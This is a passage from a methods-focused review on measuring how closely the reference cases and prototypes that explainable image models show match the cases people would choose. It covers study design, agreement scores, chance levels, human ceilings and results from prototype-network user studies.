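The X-ray most similar to the new one may come from a patient of the same build who stood at the same angle. The best example of pneumonia may be a textbook image with a large, clear patch in the left lung. The best justification may be an image that is less similar and less typical but shows the same faint patch low in the right lung as the new X-ray, from a patient whose diagnosis a later test confirmed. People need the new X-ray to judge similarity, the label to pick a typical example, and both to choose a justification.

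The word "similar" is ambiguous. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared people's triplet judgements about words with those of language models. In some of the examples where they disagreed, people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while the models chose "rat" and "dishwasher". People may sometimes judge similarity by association and models by type, though the paper cautions that a handful of examples can't establish this. Instructions should therefore specify how the cases should be similar, or researchers may mistake a different reading of the question for a disagreement about the cases.

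People who use examples to support a decision care about how close the examples are and whether they are real. Users in *Comparables XAI* (2026) preferred close examples and regarded distant ones as less reliable. They were willing to consider a close hypothetical example ahead of a more distant real one, although they trusted it somewhat less. Preferences may also depend on what the examples are for. Schoenegger and Roth look for examples that support a prediction, and contrast these with counterfactual examples, which would change it. A doctor who wants to check a diagnosis might well prefer the second kind, so asking her only for a justification could miss what she finds most useful.

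### How people pick examples to represent a category

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette studied how people choose examples to teach a category in *What Makes a Good Example?* (February 2026). They used three invented species, called daxes, veps and bems. The members of each species varied gradually in colour, shape and size along a scale from 0 to 100 between two quite different creatures. The researchers told 24 adults to imagine that they were astrobiologists training newcomers to recognise each species. For each species, participants saw its members and chose sets of one, two and three to teach with, making nine selections each.

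The researchers compared these choices with four selection rules, which they applied to the representations of two image networks. Suppose we have six pneumonia X-rays, evenly spaced from mildest (1) to most severe (6), and can show only two.

- *Typicality* ranks each case by its average similarity to all the others. It picks 3 and 4, which are nearly the same.
- *Joint representativeness* looks for a set that leaves no case far from its nearest chosen example. It picks 2 and 5.
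- *Diversity* looks for the set whose members are furthest apart. It picks 1 and 6.
- The *combined rule* adds the scores for joint representativeness and diversity.

For a chosen set S, the two scores in the combined rule are:

representativeness of S = Σ over all cases i of the highest similarity between i and any member of S

diversity of S = Σ of the distances between all pairs in S

When participants could choose only one creature, they picked the midpoint most often, in 26.4% of trials, but the next most popular choices were the two extremes, at 12.5% each. On average, their picks were not reliably closer to the middle than random ones. When they could choose two, they chose contrasting creatures, which were 22.5 points further apart on the scale than chance would predict. With three, the difference from chance rose to 33.8 points, and the most popular set was both extremes and the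 midpoint.

The researchers measured how much each rule's selections differed from people's in distance from the midpoint and in spread. The table gives the average of these two errors for the vision transformer, the network whose representations matched people better.

| Rule | Error with two examples | Error with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Joint representativeness | 0.117 | 0.033 |
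| Diversity | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Combined rule | 0.063 | 0.040 |

With the other network, joint representativeness did best with two examples, and the combined rule did best with three. In all four comparisons, the best rule used joint representativeness, either alone or combined with diversity. Typicality did very badly because it keeps picking near-duplicates. The evidence against diversity alone is weaker, since it did almost as well as the best rule with three examples.

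This was a small study of students, and its creatures vary along a single line, whereas X-rays differ in many ways at once. The error scores also compare how central and how spread out two selections are, not whether they contain the same creatures. Still, the results suggest a problem with comparing people's choices to a model's. A model that displays its three nearest cases may show three near-copies, while people asked for three examples may deliberately spread them out. This could happen even if the model and the people agreed completely about which cases were similar. Qiu and colleagues also asked how to teach a category, not how to justify a label for one new creature, and we don't know whether people would want as much variety in a justification.

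### What users want from training examples

Which cases people want as a justification depends largely on who will use it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning in areas such as health care and recruitment. Four were end users and six built models. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the current one to judge how far to trust the system, but called looking at training data a luxury that there was rarely time for. Chatbot users hoped for examples that would help them ask better questions. The developers were interested in mislabelled and unusual cases, as Barshan and colleagues had suggested, and also in cases on the border between two labels.

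A later survey by some of the same researchers, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), asked 31 developers to set up a tool for investigating a model's mistakes. For a misclassified bird and a wrong credit score, each participant chose how many training examples the tool should display, from one to ten. They chose ten 64% of the time, and nobody chose one. Some might have wanted more than ten, since that was the maximum. Participants said that a group of examples gave a better overview of the error, though some also wanted the group to be small enough to manage.

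The survey participants did not agree on what makes an example relevant. They split almost evenly between defining relevance by the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it more weight. Many chose according to their own theory of what had gone wrong. Asking people for the single best case therefore imposes a limit that none of these developers chose, though a busy doctor might welcome it.

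### Judges, labels and candidates

Laypeople are much easier to recruit than radiologists. One of HIVE's studies cost only $70 for 50 participants. Liu and colleagues used people without medical training even for X-rays. This is reasonable for measuring visual similarity, but it can't show which X-ray a doctor would accept as grounds for a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues say an ideal evaluation would use domain experts or a system's real users.

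Researchers also need to exclude people who click at random. Davoodi and colleagues admitted only workers who answered all seven qualifying questions correctly, and put two hand-picked check questions into every batch of ten. This screening improves the data, but it may also remove honest participants who see similarity differently from the researchers, making people seem to agree more than they do. So check questions should have answers that nobody could reasonably dispute.

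Liu and colleagues hid the predicted label from judges to keep their attention on the images. HIVE omitted class names so that participants couldn't answer from what they already knew. When Kim and colleagues did show the correct labels in one set of tests with heat maps, participants became slightly worse at finding the correct prediction. The researchers suspect that the names drew attention to whether the heat map covered the named object, which could be a poor guide. But people can't justify a label without knowing what it is, so a study of justification can show the label without mentioning that a model produced it, or ask people to choose their own label before seeing the model's.

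The study should include wrong predictions, since otherwise people can agree with the model simply because both recognise pneumonia. Wrong predictions let researchers distinguish whether people find a case convincing from whether they think the label is correct. Researchers can ask for the best available case for the wrong label, or let people answer that no case would justify it. They should report results for wrong predictions separately, because an average over all predictions would mostly reflect the correct ones.

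The candidates determine how hard the task is. Picking the right X-ray is easy if the alternatives are photographs of hands, but people may do little more than guess if they have to choose among five nearly identical X-rays. A useful pool contains the model's top cases, close alternatives that it ranked lower, and a few random cases with the same label. Liu and colleagues took all their candidates from the training set because the system could later show only those images. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most to each classification, so that people weren't judging matches with little effect on the result.

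Researchers need to design the display as carefully as the pool of cases. Many part-prototype systems draw a rectangle around the region that matched, but Davoodi and colleagues found that the rectangle could include parts of the bird when the match was in the background. People shown such a rectangle may approve of evidence that the model never used. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the most strongly activated area.

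Judges also shouldn't know which case the model picked, since some people defer to computers and others distrust them. When Liu and colleagues tested decision support, they shuffled the questions and the images within each question.

### Prior beliefs

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge a statement by whether we already believe it rather than by how well the argument supports it. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this with two arguments of the same form. One is that if all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. The other is that if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both are logically valid, but people reject the one about birds more often.

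The researchers tested how this affects evaluations of explanations. Participants read a question and a Wikipedia passage, and marked the words they expected a language model to give as its answer. One model was accurate. The other always returned the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without explanations, participants predicted the second model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the correct answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every question. They were apparently answering the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer.

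Other participants saw the ten words that had affected the answer most, as measured by either plain gradients or a refinement called integrated gradients. For the accurate model, people predicted 84% of its answers with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the model with the silly rule, they predicted 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. A researcher who had tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients, the wrong method for finding out that a model behaves strangely.

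In a second experiment, participants saw explanations from two models side by side and picked the model they expected to perform better. When one model was accurate and the other followed the silly rule, participants chose well with both methods, because the difference was obvious enough for them to rely on what they already knew. When the weaker model was just mediocre, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, close to chance.

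These explanations were highlighted words, but the same thing could easily happen with reference cases. A doctor who is sure that a patient has pneumonia may approve of any pneumonia X-ray shown beside the new one. Researchers can check for this by also showing a random X-ray with the correct label. Liu and colleagues included randomly chosen examples in their tests of decision support. If people accept the random X-ray almost as often as the model's choice, they are mostly judging the label.

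González and colleagues recommend testing models of different quality, removing ambiguous questions, and reducing time pressure, because people rely more on their beliefs when rushed. Time pressure is hard to reduce with online workers, who earn more by working faster. Researchers can also use an invented subject, such as the daxes, about which nobody has prior beliefs, but we can't learn from the results what a radiologist would accept.

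People may not use an explanation even when the topic is unfamiliar. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from tables of data, on topics chosen to limit prior knowledge. Some found the explanations confusing and went back to the strategy people used when they had no explanations.

### Why people choose what they choose

Thinking aloud can reveal that a participant has misunderstood the question, but it may not reveal what determined her choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements. When asked, they may name a cause that seems plausible rather than recall the process, and they are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

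In the best-known example, a study of shoppers, passers-by evaluated articles of clothing laid out in a row and heavily favoured the one on the far right, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. This is also a good reason to shuffle the images in a study of reference cases. A doctor might choose an X-ray partly because it was on the right, but sincerely say she chose it for the cloudy patch.

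Psychologists still disagree about how far to take this scepticism. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed because it was among the most cited in its field but no research programme was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics conclude too much from the clothing study because they are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

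The strongest recent evidence for self-report comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. On average, these estimates correlated with the reported weights at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films.

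*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people can also work out their reasons by observing their own behaviour, so accurate reports of those reasons don't prove introspection. Morris and colleagues therefore showed the same choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of their reasons.

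But participants in that study only had to report how they had weighed a home's listed attributes, such as its size and the traffic nearby, and an X-ray comes with no such list. Recognising that two images look alike is largely a matter of perception, and Nisbett and Wilson thought it was already clear that people have almost no awareness of how perception works. They considered it absurd to ask someone how much she had relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. A radiologist may be equally unable to say what made one lung remind her of another.

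When someone chooses an X-ray to support a diagnosis, her choice alone shows which image she accepts as a reason for the diagnosis, but not how she reached it. To find out what influenced her choice, researchers can edit the images, for example by removing a cloudy patch, and see whether she chooses differently. We can still use human-selected evidence as a standard for what people find acceptable, and compare the model's cases with it, without assuming that people have reported their own computation. Similarly, a judge cites the precedents she is prepared to defend, which may not include the case that first persuaded her.

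## Turning choices into an agreement score

After the doctor picks her X-rays and the model ranks its own, researchers can compare the two lists. The scores they can calculate depend on what they asked people to do.

| What people did | Score | What it measures | Expected value if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best case | Top-choice match | Share of inputs on which both sides have the same first choice | 1 / number of candidates |
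| Picked the k best cases | Top-k overlap | Number of shared cases, divided by k | k / number of candidates |
| Put cases in order | Rank correlation (Spearman or Kendall) | How closely the two orders match | 0 |
| Rated how similar cases are | Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line | 0 |
| Chose between two cases | Preference rate | Share of comparisons that the model's case wins | 0.5 |
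| Accepted or rejected each case | Kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0 |

### Overlap, chance level and human ceiling

In the earlier example with ten candidates, A to J, the first five had the predicted label and the model's top three were A, B and C. Suppose a person picks A, B and D. The person and the model share two of their three cases, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67.

Overlap ignores order. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also defines a stricter score, which counts an item only if it has the same rank on both lists. If the person had ranked the cases B, A, D, the stricter score would be 0. This score is usually too strict for reference cases, because the user sees all three together.

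Sometimes the lists differ in length, perhaps because the person thinks only A and B are good enough. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) includes several measures for this situation. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared cases by the number of distinct cases across both lists, which gives 2/3. The Dice index divides twice the number of shared cases by the combined length of the lists, which gives 4/5. Researchers need to say which index they used, because the same lists can get different scores.

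An overlap of 0.67 sounds good, but some of it would arise by luck. Someone who chose three of the ten cases at random would share 0.9 of a case with the model on average, so the *chance level* is 0.30. People don't agree perfectly with each other either. If two people typically overlap at 0.80, that is the *human ceiling*, and we can rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means the level people reach with each other:

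(2/3 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the researchers offer only A to E, the five cases with the predicted label. If everyone was already choosing from those five, nobody's choices change, and the overlap and the human ceiling stay the same. But the chance level doubles to 3/5:

(2/3 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) ≈ 0.33

The first score was higher largely because the doctor and the model both chose pneumonia X-rays over X-rays of another disease. They would do that even if they diagnosed pneumonia for completely different reasons, so the second score better measures whether they agree on which pneumonia X-rays matter.

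We can learn very little from a single input, because someone choosing at random would match at least two of the model's three cases 18% of the time with ten candidates and 70% of the time with five. A real study therefore averages the overlap across many inputs. Rescaling this average is safer than rescaling each input's score, because the formula divides by a number close to zero whenever people barely agree on an input.

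Labels are only one source of agreement by chance. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had language models pick the most important fifth of the sentences in web documents. Two leading models' selections overlapped by 62.3%, compared with about 20% expected from random selections. But both models tended to pick sentences of similar length in similar places. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly replaced each chosen sentence with one of similar position and length, and the overlap was still 42.0%. Researchers could do the same with X-rays by randomly replacing each chosen image with one that has the same label and comes from the same machine.

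An earlier version of this correction contained an error that made unrelated selections seem to agree. Nakayashiki and Watanabe noticed the error because a rule that always took the opening sentences appeared to agree with a random selection, when the corrected score should have been zero. Adding a random selector is an easy check for any study of this kind.

### Rankings and ratings

Rank correlation compares the order of all the cases. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of cases and asks whether the two sides put them in the same order. Spearman's uses d, the difference between a case's two ranks. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) sets out both for n items:

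Kendall = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

If the model ranks four cases A, B, C, D and a person ranks them A, B, D, C, they disagree on the order of one of the six pairs. Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Spearman's is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. Both run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. They suit studies in which people rank every case, which limits them to short lists. With only four cases, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the model's exactly.

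A swap at the bottom of the list lowers either coefficient as much as a swap at the top. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with two methods that score how much each word matters in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One method gives "great" 1.00 and the other gives it 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, and the two methods rank them in opposite orders. Kendall's coefficient is −0.43, although both methods score "great" far above every other word. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their order, is 0.99.

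Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason. However, if we leave out "great", Pearson's correlation between the other six scores is −1, so the 0.99 depends entirely on one word. One stored X-ray that is nearly a duplicate of the new one could have the same effect. Pearson's correlation also ignores differences in level. This is often convenient, because a model's distances and people's ratings have different units, but it means the correlation can be high even if people rate every case as a poor match. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of people and image classifiers, excludes correlation as an unsuitable measure of agreement.

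Rank correlation becomes very hard to interpret when people mark only a few cases in a large archive. Suppose a doctor marks three X-rays out of 1,000. The researchers must also rank the other 997, and the obvious choice is to treat them as tied. Her answers then order only 2,991 of the 499,500 pairs. Even if the model ranks her three X-rays first, Kendall's coefficient is only 0.006 and Spearman's is 0.09. If the model ranks them 101st to 103rd, where no user would see them, Spearman's coefficient only falls to 0.08.

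The tie is also artificial, because the doctor never judged those 997 X-rays to be equally good and probably didn't look at most of them. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) mentions a common criticism of Kendall's coefficient, that it is unrealistic to expect full rankings to correlate, and argues against using rank correlation as a standard test of explanations.

Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap both avoid this problem. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of each list, and Schoenegger and Roth reported it alongside the Spearman and Kendall coefficients. Researchers can also limit the comparison to cases that people considered. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines *pairwise rank agreement* as the share of pairs, within a chosen set, that both sides put in the same order. Liu and colleagues used a similar measure, triplet accuracy, which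 is the share of people's triplet judgements that match the model's distances. Random answers would score 0.5.

### Preference rates and kappa

In head-to-head comparisons, the preference rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the number of comparisons. A rate of 50% means the model is choosing no better than chance if its X-rays are compared with random ones that have the same label, but about as well as a doctor if they are compared with X-rays chosen by other doctors.

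How ties are counted can change how much people seem to agree. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of computer-generated images without knowing which model had made each image. When two people both chose an image rather than a tie, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time, a figure that isn't corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected score for several raters, was only 0.49 when ties counted as a third answer.

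Kappa compares the observed agreement, p(obs), with the agreement expected by chance, p(exp):

kappa = (p(obs) − p(exp)) / (1 − p(exp))

To apply kappa to the ten-case example, we treat each case as accepted or rejected. The person and the model both accept A and B and both reject E to J, so they agree on 8 of the 10 cases. Two sides that each accepted three cases at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, of the cases. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. For lists of equal length, kappa equals the Kuncheva index, a chance-corrected overlap that *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes as one of the two most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists. Kappa is lower than the 0.73 above because it compares the result with perfect agreement instead of the human ceiling.

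Kappa is most useful when people can accept as many cases as they like, but it then depends on how many cases each side accepts. If a doctor accepts half the cases and the model's threshold accepts 90% of them, kappa can't exceed 0.2, even if the model ranks the cases sensibly. If one side accepts every case, kappa is 0 whatever the other does.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when both sides say yes equally often, kappa is the share of answers one side would be copying from the other if it gave the rest at random. They recommend choosing test items so that people's answers split evenly between yes and no, because kappa then has this meaning even for models that say yes more or less often than people do.

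### Measuring the human ceiling

The human ceiling has to be measured with the same question and the same candidates as the model's score. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) had ten people sort each of 1,008 generated images into one of two categories. The majority vote of the other nine matched a person's answer 85.9% of the time, and including that person's own vote raised this to 88.1%. The first figure slightly understates the best possible prediction accuracy, and the second overstates it.

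Two individual participants agreed less often, on 81.3% of the images. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a model that resembles a typical person could agree with individuals more than they agree with each other. A rescaled score above 1 is therefore not necessarily an error.

The same effect can make a model look better than it is. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.42 between an AI judge and the human consensus on which philosophical counterexamples were good, and kappas of 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. A consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion, so these figures don't show that the model matches people better than they match each other. A fairer test would compare each person with the consensus of the others.

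The ceiling also rises with the number of people who judge each item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated the highest correlation that any model could reach with people's ratings of how safe a street looks. It was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The same model will look worse when compared with one doctor's ratings than with the average of ten doctors' ratings.

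Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose between pairs of AI answers and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the comparisons. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The paper then tested models only on the strong preferences. This gives a more reliable standard but removes the close calls, so a study that does this should report how many comparisons it dropped.

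### How certain the score is

If 20 doctors each judge 50 X-rays, the study has 1,000 answers but far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a doctor who likes sharp images will prefer them every time, and one strange X-ray may confuse all 20 doctors.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how much the choice of unit can change a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were equally good. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Kwon tested AI systems on eight pieces of code with planted errors, running each system three times on each piece. One system found the error in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, the p-value would be 0.017. But a system's three runs on the same code usually all succeeded or all failed, so they were not independent. When Kwon treated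 the eight pieces of code as the units, the p-value rose to 0.0625.

Researchers often forget that their items, like their participants, are a sample. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which some items produced stronger responses than others. With 64 participants, 16 items and moderate variation between items, a correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 67% on average. With 16 participants and 64 items, the reduction was 17%. Recruiting more doctors therefore can't make up for having too few X-rays, and may make a false result look more convincing.

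A good way to allow for both is to resample people and items together. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) named this method and showed that it works reasonably well even on very uneven data, such as when some people judge far more items than others. A computer draws a new group of doctors at random from the original group, returning each name before the next draw, so some doctors appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the X-rays. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, that participant's answer on that item counts six times. The computer then recalculates the score. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

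This interval tends to be a little too wide. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) found in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that the method counts random noise three times. Suppose differences between people contribute 4 to the variance of the score, differences between items contribute 3, and noise contributes 1. The true total is 8, but resampling both people and items gives 4 + 3 + (3 × 1) = 10. Resampling only people gives 4 + 1 = 5, and resampling only items gives 3 + 1 = 4. Their correction doubles the sum of these two single-resampling results and subtracts the double-resampling result, which gives 2 × (5 + 4) − 10 = 8.

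Intervals are often wider than people expect. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5, and the interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. A study of that size couldn't distinguish a model with a kappa of 0.45 from one with 0.52.

A very small panel can make a significant result impossible. Suppose each doctor on a panel prefers one of two models overall. If the models were equally good, the probability that all n doctors would prefer the same one is

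p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

With five doctors, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even a unanimous panel can't get below 0.05. Six doctors can reach 0.031, but only if they all agree. With eight doctors and one dissenter, the p-value is 0.070. The Wilcoxon test also takes account of how large each difference is, but *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* notes that its minimum with five pairs is also 0.0625. If we ask the same five doctors about more X-rays, we learn more about those five but hardly anything about other doctors. When a panel this small finds no significant difference, we can't conclude that the models are equally good.

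### What to report

An agreement score is hard to interpret unless the report also gives:

- the candidate pool, including how researchers chose the cases and how many carried the predicted label
- the chance level for the whole pool, and for the cases with the predicted label alone
- the human ceiling, with the number of people behind it and whether it compares individuals with each other or with a consensus
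- a 95% interval that allows for differences between people and between inputs
- all of these figures separately for correct and wrong predictions.

The last item affects how researchers choose their inputs. Suppose the average overlap is 0.75 on 90 correct predictions and 0.35 on 10 wrong ones, with a chance level of 0.30. The overall average is 0.71, even though people and the model agree only slightly more than chance when the model is wrong. But ten wrong predictions are too few to be sure of that, so a study should include more of them than the model would normally make.

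## What comparisons of model and human choices have found

Unlike the doctor in the hospital example, who chose an X-ray herself, participants in most studies of case-based models have only judged cases that a model chose, by rating how similar they look or saying whether they are convincing. The exception below is a study of human-rights judges, who had cited their precedents before anyone trained a model on them. Researchers have mostly reported weak agreement between model and human choices, but some of the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they look.

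### Similarity scores and people's ratings

Kim and colleagues ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in 2022, as part of HIVE. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the answers lead it to a species. HIVE consisted of 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. Some of them saw heat maps instead of prototypes. These came from either GradCAM, which computes heat maps for an ordinary trained network, or BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

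Participants rated the two prototype models' matches from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). The researchers hid the models' similarity scores. According to the *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, they also shuffled ProtoPNet's prototypes, which normally appear in order of similarity. For ProtoTree, the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings was 0.06, so the scores barely predicted how similar people found the matches.

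The ProtoPNet result is much harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues report Spearman correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, and infer a gap between people and the model because neither is statistically significant. Their wording implies that a negative correlation would indicate agreement, probably because they gave the most similar prototype rank 1. Correlations of this size would give the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, with only about ten data points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.52 in the direction of agreement has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. That range is compatible with both strong agreement and none, so the result is poor evidence that ProtoPNet and people judge similarity differently.

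Carelessness among participants probably doesn't explain the low figures. In the ProtoPNet tasks, people gave an average rating of 2.9 to the prototypes of species they judged correct, and 2.0 or 2.1 to those of species they judged incorrect. For ProtoTree, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. People apparently understood that the model predicts the species whose prototypes look most similar, although some may have chosen a species first and then rated its prototypes generously.

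Davoodi and colleagues criticised HIVE for testing only two prototype models on a single set of bird photographs, and for hiding the scores those models use to reach a decision. They also objected to its use of rectangles to mark the matching regions. This objection matters more for the 0.06 correlation, because some low ratings may reflect the display rather than the match. HIVE also doesn't report how closely people's ratings agree with one another. If people's ratings of bird parts barely correlate, no model could match them well.

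### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in 2023. They compared six prototype classifiers with ACE, which finds recurring image parts without classifying anything. Their photographs showed 200 species of birds, 196 models of cars, and seven groups of dogs, cats and related animals. All the classifiers used the same small image network. Each had to reach 70% accuracy on birds and cars and 90% on the other animals. Only ProtoPool fell short, reaching 50% on cars.

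The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, participants judged prototypes shown on their own. In the second, they judged matches between a prototype and a new photograph. Each of these experiments had a head-to-head version and a version with the options "Both" and "None". In the third, participants guessed which label the model had chosen. The table gives the results as percentages.

| System | Prototype won | Prototype accepted | Match won | Match accepted | Label guessed |
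|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73 | 95 | 72 | 43 | 93 |
| ProtoTree | 64 | 90 | 52 | 35 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 52 | 66 | 64 | 40 | 96 |
| ProtoPool | 47 | 61 | 48 | 32 | 49 |
| SPARROW | 39 | 52 | 44 | 37 | 85 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38 | 60 | 46 | 35 | 90 |
| ACE | 38 | 53 | 23 | 31 | – |

For every system, people accepted more than half of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches between a prototype and part of a new photograph. They could usually see what a prototype was meant to show, such as a head or a wheel, but often couldn't see why the model had matched it to that part of the photograph. The difference was largest for ProtoTree, where people accepted 90% of the prototypes and 35% of the matches.

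Most of the later systems were attempts to improve on ProtoPNet, but only TesNet's matches did better than ProtoPNet's overall. ProtoPNet's matches won 50.4% of direct comparisons with TesNet's, which is effectively a tie.

The order of the other systems is less certain. The version with "Both" and "None" used 1,984 pairs of matches, or about 570 judgements per system if the researchers spread them evenly. With that many judgements, each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, or more if answers from the same person or about the same photograph tended to be similar. SPARROW, Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are within two points of one another, which is less than that margin. Win rates can also exaggerate a difference. ProtoPool's matches beat ACE's in 76% of direct comparisons, but people accepted 32% of ProtoPool's matches and 31% of ACE's.

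It is also hard to know how bad an acceptance rate of 43% is. The researchers didn't include random pairs of bird parts, which would have shown how often people accept a match by chance, or pairs that other people had chosen as good matches. The ACE pairs provide a partial comparison. Each pair contained two image parts that ACE had grouped under one concept, and people rejected 69% of these pairs too, so the participants may have been strict.

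### Why accurate models can make poor matches

While preparing these experiments, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that some systems were accurate with only one prototype per class. TesNet classified the seven groups of animals with about 88% accuracy using seven prototypes. But the prototypes looked very different from the parts of the photographs they matched. This was the researchers' own observation, and they didn't ask participants to rate this version of TesNet.

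The classifier only has to tell the classes apart. Suppose a photograph of a fox is 9 units from the fox prototype and 12 units from the wolf prototype. The model correctly outputs "fox" because 9 is less than 12, even if people would only see a resemblance between images within 2 units of each other. A person who sees the photograph and the fox prototype side by side expects them to be close, but training rewards the model for making the fox prototype closer than the alternatives.

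In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) saw the same thing with computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. In one dataset, each class had two shapes that appeared in no other class. They gave ProtoPNet two prototypes per class and hoped it would learn one for each shape, but the two were nearly identical, because recognising one shape was enough to identify the class. In another dataset, where classes shared some shapes, all the prototypes for one class showed the background, yet the model was still highly accurate. ProtoTree recognised one class by ruling out the other two. A person asked to justify that label would presumably point to a shape in the picture rather than to the absence of the other classes' shapes.

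### Recognising the label from the cases

People may find individual matches odd but still be able to tell what a set of cases supports. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested this by showing fifteen people the prototypes for one of ten everyday categories, such as snowmobiles, and asking them to name the category. The participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's, compared with 10% by guessing.

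ProtoTree was at a disadvantage because many of its prototypes don't belong to the category it predicts. The researchers remark that most of its prototypes for one snowmobile would suggest an aeroplane. ProtoPNet's prototypes sometimes showed the whole snowmobile, which makes the game very easy. Participants still rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the category. The game also didn't show participants a new photograph, so it couldn't reveal bad matches between prototypes and new images. In the researchers' examples, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a snowmobile's skis to wheels, tracks and an entire vehicle.

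In a similar task, reported in the last column of Davoodi and colleagues' table, participants saw a photograph with the ten prototypes it activated most strongly. Each prototype had a confidence score and a number that stood for its species or car model, and participants guessed which number the model had chosen. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, even though people accepted only 40% of its matches. But they could succeed without looking at the pictures, by noticing which number appeared most often with high scores. The result shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic, which is useful, but it has little to do with whether they would choose the same cases.

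The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for 39%. A short list of its prototypes would therefore usually leave out evidence that decided the outcome.

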